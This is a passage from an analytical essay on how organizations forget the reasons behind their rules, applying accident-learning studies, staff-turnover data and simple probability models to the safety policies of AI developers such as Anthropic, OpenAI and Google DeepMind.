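According to Tian and colleagues, Santos and others found that unusual commit messages tended to accompany failed builds, in which the program could not be assembled properly after the change. But a programmer in a hurry may write both a careless message and careless code. It would be more informative to have two groups of engineers change the same program and give only one group the original reasons.

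Engineers can sometimes recover part of what a team failed to document. *Uncovering Architectural Design Decisions* (2017) presents a tool that identifies past decisions from a project's code history and its records of reported problems, with high accuracy in the researchers' tests. A policy team might do something similar with old drafts and emails, but an argument that people settled in conversation would be harder to recover.

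These counts show how many reasons people record when they make a decision. They don't measure how fast organizations forget those reasons, and they are weak evidence of how many a newcomer could find and understand ten years later.

### How long the lessons of an accident last

Accident research comes closer to giving a rate of forgetting. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) studied fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006, using data on 938 fatal incidents and 20,864 mines. A news release from BYU, where he worked, gives the main results. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85 percent lower for two years. The effect then began to fade, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by only 7 percent, and that effect was gone after a year.

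The exact course of the decline is uncertain because fatal accidents are rare. Madsen said that a given mine has one only about every 250 years. At that rate, about seven or eight of the 938 incidents would be followed by another at the same mine within two years, and an 85 percent reduction would leave about one. Mines that have had an accident are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the real numbers may be higher, but the estimate seems to depend on few repeat accidents.

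Madsen couldn't tell from his data why the effect faded. He pointed to the industry's turnover of 37 percent a year and suggested that people took their memory of the accident with them when they left. If departures were spread evenly across the workforce, 40 percent of the original workers would remain after two years and 10 percent after five. That fits the return to normal by the fifth year, but not the first two years, when the mine was still much safer even though most of the witnesses would have left. Turnover is often concentrated among recent recruits, though, so more of the witnesses may have stayed.

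The miners also may not have forgotten any reasons. Madsen described a fatal accident as a wake-up call that leads people to pay extra attention to safety procedures they already have. That attention may be most of what fades, so miners could know exactly why they have to test for gas and still start to skip the test after a few quiet years. Government inspectors might also watch a mine closely after a death and less closely later. The five years are therefore not an estimate of how long people remember why a rule exists.

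Other mines became safer too, though only by 2.5 to 3 percent. This effect grew three or four years after the accident, when the effect at the mine itself was fading, and then tapered off. The news release attributes this growth to tighter regulation. If that is right, a rule can give people who never saw the accident some of the benefit of its lesson, even if they don't know why the rule exists.

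Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found a similar rise and decline in the drug industry. Their *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) develops a theory from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tests it on pharmaceutical firms. The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of the 146 firms had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons.

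After such an error, firms applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. The researchers interpret this as a shift from innovation to safety. The shift weakened over time, though the university's account gives no rate. In a later article, *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro names complacency as the most common cause of forgetting, ahead of others such as turnover and new leadership. After a long period without a serious error, people start to see old warning signs as normal.

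Patents and trials show where a firm puts its effort, so this study has the same limitation as Madsen's. A firm that returns to innovation may still know exactly what went wrong, and may be right to return if it has fixed the problem. But complacency threatens safety rules even when everyone knows the reasons for them, because people may stop believing that those reasons still matter.

Broekema draws on work like this to argue that organizations learn in cycles. They learn a lot during a crisis and for some time afterwards, then lose lessons faster than they gain them until the next crisis. How well prepared they are for it depends on how much they retain and how long the quiet period lasts. Broekema gives no rates of forgetting, but expects the risk to be highest when an outside body, such as an official inquiry, learns the lesson first and then has to pass it on.

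### Forgotten reasons and outdated reasons

A reason can also lose its value while everyone still remembers it. Suppose an AI developer requires biologists to mark every answer in a safety test because its automatic marking system makes too many mistakes. If new evidence two years later shows that the system has become more accurate than the biologists, the reason for the rule no longer holds.

An estimate of λ can't distinguish these two kinds of loss, because it reflects only how much past experience still helps with present work. Suppose a firm forgets 2 percent of its knowledge each month, and another 3 percent of what it knows goes out of date. The share that is still both known and useful is

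λ = 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.95

After a year, about 54 percent of the original stock of knowledge still helps the firm, but its staff remember 78 percent of the original stock. If the firm instead forgot 3 percent a month and 2 percent a month went out of date, λ would be the same.

Benkard could partly separate forgetting from knowledge no longer being needed at Lockheed because he knew when the company had introduced the L-1011-500. Researchers often don't have such a date. Conceptual articles can blur the difference too. Broekema includes a changing environment among seven explanations for forgetting, and gives the example of a new digital system that makes a meeting between officials redundant. Officials who then stop meeting have lost a practice they no longer need.

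For someone who has to decide whether to keep a rule, the two kinds of loss have different consequences:

| | The reason still holds | New evidence has overturned it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff know the reason** | They can defend the rule | They can change or drop the rule |
| **Nobody knows the reason** | They may drop a rule they need | They may keep a rule that no longer helps |

The two errors in the bottom row match two of the harms that *One Size Fits All?* describes in software: broken design rules and obsolete decisions. A reason is therefore worth keeping on record even after it no longer holds. If the staff know that biologists mark the answers only because the automatic system used to be unreliable, they can test the system again and perhaps free the biologists for other work. Otherwise, they may keep the rule for years in case it protects against something they haven't thought of.

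Architecture decision records offer a simple way to show that a team once had a reason for a decision it has since replaced. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that each record has a status, such as "accepted" or "superseded", and that teams keep superseded records instead of deleting them. But the standard format has no place to record who had the authority to make the decision or how someone could challenge it. A safety policy would probably need both, since the people who want to change a rule may not be entitled to do so.

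The record also needs enough detail for a reader to judge whether the evidence still applies. *Proof of Concept as a First-Class Architectural Decision Instrument* (Antognolli and Petrillo, 2026) discusses software teams that build a small trial version to see whether a design will work. Teams often justify a decision by the trial's result without properly recording its assumptions, measurements and limits, which makes the decision hard to reassess when conditions change. A safety rule based on a model evaluation can have the same problem. If developers record only that the model failed a dangerous task, a later reader can't tell how hard the testers tried or whether a newer model would pass.

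The difference between losing knowledge and knowledge going out of date matters most where the technology changes quickly. Lockheed rarely changed its methods once production had started, so Benkard's half-life of 17 months probably reflects mostly lost experience and is a poor guide to how fast an AI developer's reasons go out of date. A developer could keep all its staff, write everything down and still find after two years that many of its reasons no longer hold. The people who knew the original evidence would be best able to notice this.

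## Staff turnover and written reasons at AI developers

The reasons behind an AI developer's safety policy survive in the memories of the people who worked on it and in what they wrote down. Outsiders can follow some staff departures through news reports and read what the company publishes, but they can't see its internal notes, drafts or meeting records. A reason missing from the public documents may still be recorded internally.

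### Moderate departures, rapid growth

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate what share of employees at the large AI developers were still there two years after joining. Its estimates were 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the Anthropic employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023.

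If people left at a steady rate, OpenAI lost about 18 percent of these recruits a year and Anthropic about 11 percent. Both rates are well below the 37 percent a year that Madsen reported for American coal mining and the 300 percent at the smartphone factories. "High turnover" is therefore a poor description of these companies as a whole, at least for people who joined before 2023. The figures depend on profiles that people write themselves, and can't be used to tell whether newer recruits have left faster.

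Zeki Data, a British data company, has more recent figures. It used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports the main results, which appear here next to SignalFire's:

| Company | Still there after two years | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022 |
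|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not reported |

The growth figures are far more unusual than the retention figures. At Anthropic's growth rate of 152 percent a year, a staff becomes 16 times as large in three years. Even if nobody had left, only about 6 percent of Anthropic's researchers would have been there three years earlier, around when it published its first safety policy. The share would be 13 percent at OpenAI's growth rate and about 50 percent at DeepMind's.

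Growth dilutes experience at AI developers, as it did on the cod-cutting line that López and Suñé studied, because each newcomer is less likely than the last to work near an early employee.

Growth also makes the ratio of hires to departures hard to interpret, because a company can raise it just by hiring more. If OpenAI started a year with 100 researchers, ended it with 197 and hired 5.7 people for each one who left, then about 21 people left. The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 7 departures. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. DeepMind's ratio covers a single quarter, but it was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so departures there have risen relative to hiring.

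Neither dataset separates out the people who write safety policies. Zeki leaves out managers, executives and non-technical staff, who probably do much of that work. The safety teams are also small. In a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone who works on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A company-wide average could hide almost any turnover rate in a group that small.

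Zeki comes closest to tracking a particular document's authors in its count for AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Five years after the 2021 paper, 13 of its 29 named authors had left the company. Nolan adds that, according to the Financial Times, DeepMind moved most of the authors to other projects in the year before July 2026, so many of those who stayed were working on other subjects.

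### OpenAI's safety leaders

In 2024, people who worked on the long-term risks of AI seem to have left OpenAI much faster than other employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, estimated that of about 30 people who had worked on these risks, only about 16 were left in August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). With turnover of 18 percent a year, a group of 30 would lose about five people annually.

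The count comes from one critic of the company, Kokotajlo, and depends on whom he included. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Most of the people he named were researchers, who may have known the evidence about dangerous models without helping to write the company's safety policy.

That policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, traced who ran it up to April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) covers the departures of the following year:

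| When | Who | Role at OpenAI | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Heads of the Superalignment team | Left; OpenAI disbanded the team |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | Head of Preparedness | Moved to research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | Alignment lead | Joined Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI | Left; OpenAI disbanded his team |
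| November 2024 | Lilian Weng | Safety lead | Left, later joined Thinking Machines Lab |
| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of Preparedness | Moved to a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal | Chair of the Safety Advisory Group in 2025 | Left |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | Left |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, former head of Mission Alignment | Left |

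Candela gave up the job about three weeks before OpenAI published the second version of the framework in April 2025, but a company spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing it. He also stayed at OpenAI, so a colleague with a question about the framework could still have asked him. The same was true of Mądry, at least at first.

OpenAI then put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose leaders serve one-year terms. The spokesperson said the rotation was meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives. Sixteen months passed between the first two versions of the framework. If later revisions are that far apart, a leader will often have to revise rules that a predecessor introduced.

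The end of the Mission Alignment team probably matters less to the framework. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees to other teams. Panda (2026) covered the news that February in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, and neither article connects the team with the framework.

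Achiam, who had led the team, left in July after nearly nine years at the company. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarizes a report in Wired, says he told staff that no single incident had led him to leave.

The timing of the 2026 departures may matter more than their number. When one experienced person leaves a team, a colleague can usually explain the history to the replacement. In July 2026, three senior people with years of involvement in safety left within a few weeks, and Axios cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization. News reports can't show what the three handed over before leaving.

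OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise its board. It included the chief executive and five other senior staff members. By April 2025, according to Obsolete, only two of those five still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

### Who is left to ask

Anthropic has had less turnover at the top. Under its policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose any change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's oversight trust. Dario Amodei has been chief executive since before the policy's first version. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely go on running the company through a special class of shares. The founders should know why they approved the main commitments, though they may not remember why a drafter chose a particular number.

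Google DeepMind lost several of its best-known researchers in 2026. In August its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave up day-to-day control but stayed on as chairman and as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

People who leave can also preserve a policy's history from outside the company. When OpenAI published its second framework, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, said he was glad overall to see an update, but pointed out that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Such tests help show how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it for a harmful purpose. A reader who had not seen the first framework would have had no reason to look for that promise in the second.

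Anthropic promises in its policy not to impose agreements that would discourage former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. That makes it easier for someone like Adler to speak up. But it may not help much with detailed explanations, because a rule may be based on test results that a former employee has to keep confidential.

Many employees who leave one AI developer join another. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to Nolan. Their knowledge stays in the industry and may improve the new employer's policy, but the old employer would have to ask a competitor's employee why it once chose a rule.

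Even long-serving employees may never have known the reasons. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was kept in separate parts of the company, and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised". If that was common, retention figures overstate how many people could explain the policy, and a company depends heavily on the few who can.

### What Anthropic's changelog explains

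Anthropic ends its policy with a changelog that covers all nine versions. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Reasons in the changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy | None |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New thresholds, more flexible testing | For most changes |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold, AI research threshold split in two | For some changes |
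| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | In detail |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Link to a separate post |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold, stated freedom to pause | Brief |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for the oversight trust | None |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons | One clause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fewer readers of unredacted reports, AI research threshold revised again | For most changes |

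The company has also published a "redline", a copy of the policy that marks every change of wording, for five of the eight amendments. There are none for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0. Two of these were the largest revisions, for which a redline would be hard to read, but in which readers are also most likely to miss a deletion.

Some of the explanations prevent mistakes that later readers would naturally make. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a threshold that automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep operating without human help. In 2024 Anthropic changed the policy so that such a model would only prompt more testing and preparation. It explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. Without that explanation, a later reader might take the 2023 threshold for a firm judgement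 that any such model was dangerous.

Other explanations are spread over more than one document. The 2024 version also raised the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. The company says in the changelog that the shorter interval had made teams put frequent tests ahead of better ones. Anthropic (2026) adds, on a separate page of policy updates, that it had finished its latest round three days late, and argues that the delay improved the results. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the changelog wouldn't know that the company had relaxed the deadline after missing it.

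The AI research threshold had a different problem, which was ambiguous wording. The threshold is meant to identify when AI dramatically speeds up the development of more AI. One test in the February 2026 version was whether AI had compressed two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April the company said it meant the pace of progress.

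In July the company also decided that it would not count a case where progress held steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It wrote that the issue had come up in discussion and that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The drafters seem to have had a general idea of the danger and worked out what it implied only when people asked. Some of the reasoning that a newcomer might look for in the February version didn't exist yet, so those gaps appeared without anyone forgetting anything.

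Anthropic keeps old goals as well as old rules. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out planned safety work, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves goals that the company has completed or changed. One goal was to build an internal method, at least as effective as its public reward programme, for finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The archived entry gives the goal's original wording, why the company might need the method, how confident it was of success and when it completed the work. Software teams keep superseded decision records in a similar way.

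### The history of one amended rule

Anthropic's rules require it to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it promised these reports to all staff with regular security clearance. According to the changelog, it cut the number because some information might be important for assessing a risk but too sensitive to share so widely, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth". Staff with regular clearance still receive a version with minimal redactions.

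At a company growing this fast, a promise to share a document with all staff covers more people every month, even if the wording stays the same. The old rule had therefore become riskier. A few years from now, a manager worried about leaks would learn from the changelog that the company had already cut the readership once for the same reason, and that the drafters had rejected the alternative of continuing to share the full report with everyone.

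She could put together most of the reasoning from three places:

| What she wants to know | Where she could find it |
|---|---|
| What the rule was before | Changelog for version 3.4 |
| Why the company changed it | Changelog for version 3.4 |
| What the readers are for | Section on external review |
| Why the minimum is 200 | Not explained in these passages |

The two reasons she can find conflict, since fewer readers mean fewer leaks but also fewer people who might object to heavy redactions. The figure of 200 is presumably a compromise between them.

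The reports themselves are another place to look for such explanations. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to the AI research threshold and to redactions.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

The largest amendment, version 3.0, removed the policy's central promise. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment could have obliged the company to pause while its competitors went ahead. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

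In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped in 2023 that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards quickly and encourage other companies to adopt similar rules. It had also hoped that the policy's thresholds would mark moments when it could show governments evidence of danger and ask them to act.

The company then explains in the announcement why it changed course. Capability tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The company had considered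 defining those safeguards in a way that made them easy to meet, but decided this would go against the spirit of the policy.

The announcement therefore covers all three parts of policy reasoning: the danger, the evidence and a rejected alternative. Few of the software teams in the studies of commit messages wrote down as much. But the announcement is also a company's defence of its decision to weaken a promise, and its account of the hopes of 2023 appeared two and a half years later. A historian would want to compare it with what the drafters wrote at the time.

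Independent accounts can help preserve the reasoning behind a policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes both the old policy and the new one. It concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

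Later events show that a company's rules are an incomplete guide to its intentions. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 of its policy was still the latest two days later, so the company had paused without amending the policy. Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause even when no rule requires it. Someone who knew only that Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment might have concluded that it no longer saw any reason to pause. However, the new pause is narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training.

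### OpenAI and Google

Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" in its second framework, released in April 2025. His wording suggests that he had to compare the versions himself to find the missing promise about testing specially trained models. Readers can learn what a developer removed by making such comparisons, but they can only guess why.

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, followed by new versions in February 2025, September 2025 and 2026. The company sometimes states a rule's purpose in the same sentence as the rule, as in the provision on alert thresholds. Such an explanation is hard to lose because anyone who copies the rule into a new version will probably copy the purpose too. But an explanation of only a line or two usually leaves out the evidence and the alternatives.

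AI developers may be publishing less of the evidence behind their safety rules. Nolan cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in its products, by introducing stricter reviews of research papers and delaying some of them for six months. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. At OpenAI, Brundage gave limits on publishing as one reason he resigned, and Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of advanced AI. Safety rules depend on evidence such as studies of what can go wrong with a model. A company that keeps these studies private may still have them on file, but former employees and outside researchers can't use them to explain the rules.

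### A document that gives its reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution governs how Claude should behave, so it isn't a safety framework like the Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs what the company does about the risks of its models. But it is a useful example of how a developer can write rules and reasons together. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

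One rule is that Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, with safety meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight. The company explains that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, and it limits the rule to the present phase of AI development. Before changing the rule, a reader in ten years would therefore know to check whether people had found a reliable way to tell if a model's values were sound, but would have no such test for the rule about 200 employees.

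A similar explanation next to each provision of a safety framework would make the reasons easier to find, but the company would have a longer document to keep up to date. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly to shape how Claude behaves, so it provides no evidence about whether employees would remember those reasons any better.

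## What the estimates predict for a safety policy

Suppose three people at an AI developer draft a rule that testers must repeat the hacking tests whenever the company gives a released model a new tool, such as a web browser. They have seen a model fail the tests and then pass them once it could browse. They considered limiting the rule to tools that run code, but decided that nobody could reliably predict which tools would let a model pass. They write down only the rule, and for the next 18 months nobody discusses the reasons.

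With no new discussion to add to the stock of knowledge, the published estimates give very different forecasts:

| Where the estimate comes from | λ | Reasoning left after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 study | 0.75 a month | 0.6% |
| Ambulance companies | 0.699 a quarter | 12% |
| Lockheed's L-1011 | 0.96 a month | 48% |
| Components factory, architectural engineers | about 1 | all of it |

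These figures describe different workplaces, so averaging them or treating them as a margin of error would be a mistake. The forecast depends on which workplace a policy team resembles, and this team doesn't closely resemble any of them. The components factory used its knowledge every day, and the architectural engineers presumably kept drawings. These drafters didn't write down their reasons, and nobody has needed those reasons since, so full retention seems unlikely.

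The lowest forecast isn't believable either, at least while the drafters are still around. A λ of 0.75 a month would leave 18 percent of the reasoning after six months, and people who argued over a rule in January would surely remember more than that in July. Lockheed's 48 percent looks more reasonable, but mainly because the highest and lowest forecasts are so hard to believe, which is a weak reason to trust it.

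It's also unclear what it would mean to retain 48 percent of a reason. The drafters might remember the test with the browser but forget why they rejected the narrower rule. Or the company's staff might be able to explain 48 of every 100 rules of this age, which would be easier to check.

Benkard notes that λ combines losses from departures with individual forgetting and lack of practice. For a team of three, modeling departures directly therefore makes more sense.

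### Will any of the drafters still be there?

Let s be the chance that a drafter leaves in any one year. The chance that she is still there after t years is (1 − s)^t. If n drafters make their decisions independently, the chance that all of them have gone is

[1 − (1 − s)^t]^n

If each drafter has a 20 percent chance of leaving each year, each has a 36 percent chance of having left after two years. The chance that all three have left is 0.36 cubed, or about 5 percent. It rises to about 17 percent if the yearly chance of leaving is 33 percent. After 18 months, the age of the rule in the example, these chances are 2 percent and 9 percent.

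But people on the same team often don't leave independently. A company may dissolve the team, or one resignation may lead to others. If the three drafters would only leave together, the chance that none remains after two years rises to 36 percent, or 55 percent at the higher rate, the same as with one drafter.

Real teams are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each drafter has a 20 percent chance of leaving independently each year, and the company has a 10 percent chance each year of dissolving the team, in which case everyone on it leaves. The chance that no drafter is left after two years is then 23 percent, mostly because the team might be dissolved. OpenAI disbanded two teams concerned with the dangers of advanced AI in 2024 alone, so that risk is plausible.

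The formula also assumes that each drafter knows all the reasoning. If only one does, n is 1 and the chance of losing it is again 36 percent, even if the other two stay. Or each might know a different part. One might remember the browser test, another the discussion of alternatives, and the third what evidence would have changed their minds. At 20 percent turnover a year, the chance that all three are still there after two years is only 26 percent, so a company with this much turnover will probably lose some of the reasoning, though it is unlikely to lose all of it.

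### The same model with real turnover

SignalFire's retention figures can replace the invented rates. If R is the share of recruits still at the company after two years, the yearly chance of leaving is 1 − √R.

| Company | Yearly chance of leaving | All three gone after 2 years | All three gone after 5 years | Gone after 2 years if they leave together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11% | 0.8% | 8% | 20% |
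| Google DeepMind | 12% | 1% | 10% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 4% | 25% | 33% |
| Meta | 20% | 5% | 30% | 36% |

On these figures, most two-year-old rules should still have a drafter at the company, unless a whole team has left together. Companies vary more for five-year-old rules.

But people who write safety policies may not leave at the average rate. At twelve large technology companies, SignalFire (2026) found attrition of about 9 percent among engineers and 13 percent among sales staff and designers. The difference may be much larger at OpenAI, where, by Kokotajlo's count, the number of people working on long-term risks fell from about 30 to 16. If that took a year, 47 percent left, and at that rate there would be a 37 percent chance that three drafters would all be gone after two years.

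Anthropic's past retention may also be a poor guide to its future. The company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, which made many employees rich. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo asked whether they would now leave. Early employees probably gained the most, and they are also the most likely to know the reasons for the oldest rules. If the listing raised their yearly chance of leaving from 11 percent to 30 percent, the chance of losing all three drafters within two years would rise from 0.8 percent to 13 percent. That chance could be even higher, because a stock listing gives everyone a reason to leave at about the same time.

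### Growth without forgetting

At a fast-growing company, the drafters can all stay and still become hard to find. If headcount is multiplied by g each year, the share of staff who were there when the rule was drafted is

[(1 − s) / g]^t

Suppose a company has 100 employees when it drafts its safety policy, and it doubles in size every year while 20 percent of its existing staff leave. After two years it has 400 employees, and 64 of them, or 16 percent, were there when the policy was drafted.

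Anthropic's actual figures are close to this. Its headcount grew from around 500 in late 2023 to about 2,300 in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). If 80 percent of the 500 stayed, they made up 17 percent of the staff two years later. Growth has since sped up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing, gives roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. Even if nobody had left, only 18 percent of the September staff would have been there 21 months earlier. If people left at SignalFire's rate, the figure would be about 15 percent.

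The share of today's employees who were at Anthropic when it wrote its first safety policy, from September 2023, is smaller and less certain. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* puts the company's headcount that year at 300, well below Fortune's figure. The share is between 4 and 7 percent, depending on which headcount is closer to the truth.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This is not a company figure, but it is plausible because headcount doubles about every eight months at the growth rate in the filing, so about half the staff would have joined in that time. If he is right and the company grew at the same pace before that, about three-quarters of the staff have joined since an 18-month-old rule was drafted.

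Dilution makes it less likely that the people revising a rule will include someone who knows its history. If the 400-person company in the example picked five employees at random to revise the rule, there would be a 42 percent chance that none of them had worked there when it was drafted. The chance that the five included one of two remaining drafters would be about 2.5 percent.

A manager who knows who drafted a rule can message that person instead of picking a colleague at random, and this takes seconds however many people have joined since. So growth makes the reasoning behind a rule harder to find mainly when nobody knows whom to ask, and a company could avoid much of this problem by keeping a list of who drafted each rule.

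### Records, reviews and handovers

The table below compares three measures a developer can take to preserve the reasoning behind the rule. For each measure, it shows the chance that the reasoning is lost after two years. The effectiveness figures are invented, so the comparison between columns matters more than the exact percentages.

| What the company does | Leave separately, 20% a year | Leave separately, 33% a year | Leave together, 20% a year | Leave together, 33% a year |
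|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 17% | 36% | 55% |
| Half of those who leave successfully brief a successor | 0.7% | 3% | 36% | 55% |
| Two colleagues on other teams learn the reasons at a review soon after drafting | 0.6% | 5% | 5% | 17% |
| A written record that later staff find and understand 60% of the time | 2% | 7% | 14% | 22% |

Handovers work very well when people leave one at a time. A 50 percent success rate halves the yearly chance that a drafter's knowledge leaves with her, and the effect multiplies across three drafters. Handovers are most needed when the company dissolves the team, but then they do nothing because there is no successor to brief.

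The review helps in both cases because the two colleagues work outside the drafting team. If they leave independently of the drafters and of each other, a company that loses the whole drafting team still has two people who can explain the rule. Inviting two more members of that team would help much less, since they would probably leave when the drafters did.

Regular reviews would also keep the reasons in use. David and Brachet suggest that firms can slow the decay of skills with frequent refreshers or by limiting periods of inactivity. Suppose the company reviewed the rule every six months and each review restored everything people had forgotten. With Lockheed's λ, 78 percent of the reasoning would be left just before the review at 18 months, compared with 48 percent if nobody had discussed it. With the 1990 estimate for the Liberty ships, 18 percent would be left, compared with under 1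 percent. These percentages are optimistic because a review can't restore a detail that everyone present has forgotten and nobody wrote down.

This is one reason to combine reviews with written records. David and Brachet argue that failing to record experience makes both kinds of loss worse, because existing staff have nothing to refresh their memories with and new staff have nothing to learn from. A record is the only measure in the table that can still work after everyone who knew the reasons has left. The 14 percent in the table may be too low, because a team that closes in a hurry may leave its files disorganized.

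People also have to read the record, and at AI developers they may have less and less time to do so. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees in that position are probably much more likely to read a two-sentence explanation next to the rule than a ten-page memo in a folder. They could also ask an agent to search for the reason, but the agent would not find it if the drafters never wrote it down.

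### A drafter who is there but doesn't help

The drafter model assumes that the reasoning is safe while the drafter is still employed. But she may have forgotten it, or the people who change the rule may never ask her. At the children's charity that Foroughi and Al-Amoudi studied, long-serving staff still knew the old stories but hardly ever told them.

Both problems can go into the formula. Let m be the chance that a drafter who is still there remembers the reason accurately, and c the chance that whoever wants to change the rule asks the drafters at all. The chance that the reason comes to light is then

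c × {1 − [1 − m(1 − s)^t]^n}

If three people drafted a rule two years ago and each had a 20 percent chance of leaving each year, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them is still there. That is also the chance that a manager learns the reason for the rule, provided the manager always asks and the remaining drafters always remember. The chance falls to 69 percent if each remaining drafter has only a 50 percent chance of remembering, and to 34 percent if there is also only a 50 percent chance that anyone asks.

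Asking matters so much because another drafter may remember what one has forgotten, but if the manager doesn't ask, it makes no difference how many drafters are available. In this example, making sure that someone always asks would raise the chance from 34 to 69 percent, while giving every drafter a perfect memory would raise it only to 48 percent. A company could require anyone who proposes an amendment to contact a drafter first, or to state the rule's original purpose in the proposal.

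Nobody has measured m or c at an AI developer. The values of one half in this example could easily be too high or too low, so the model is more useful for working out what to measure than for predicting a number.

### How to test the forecasts

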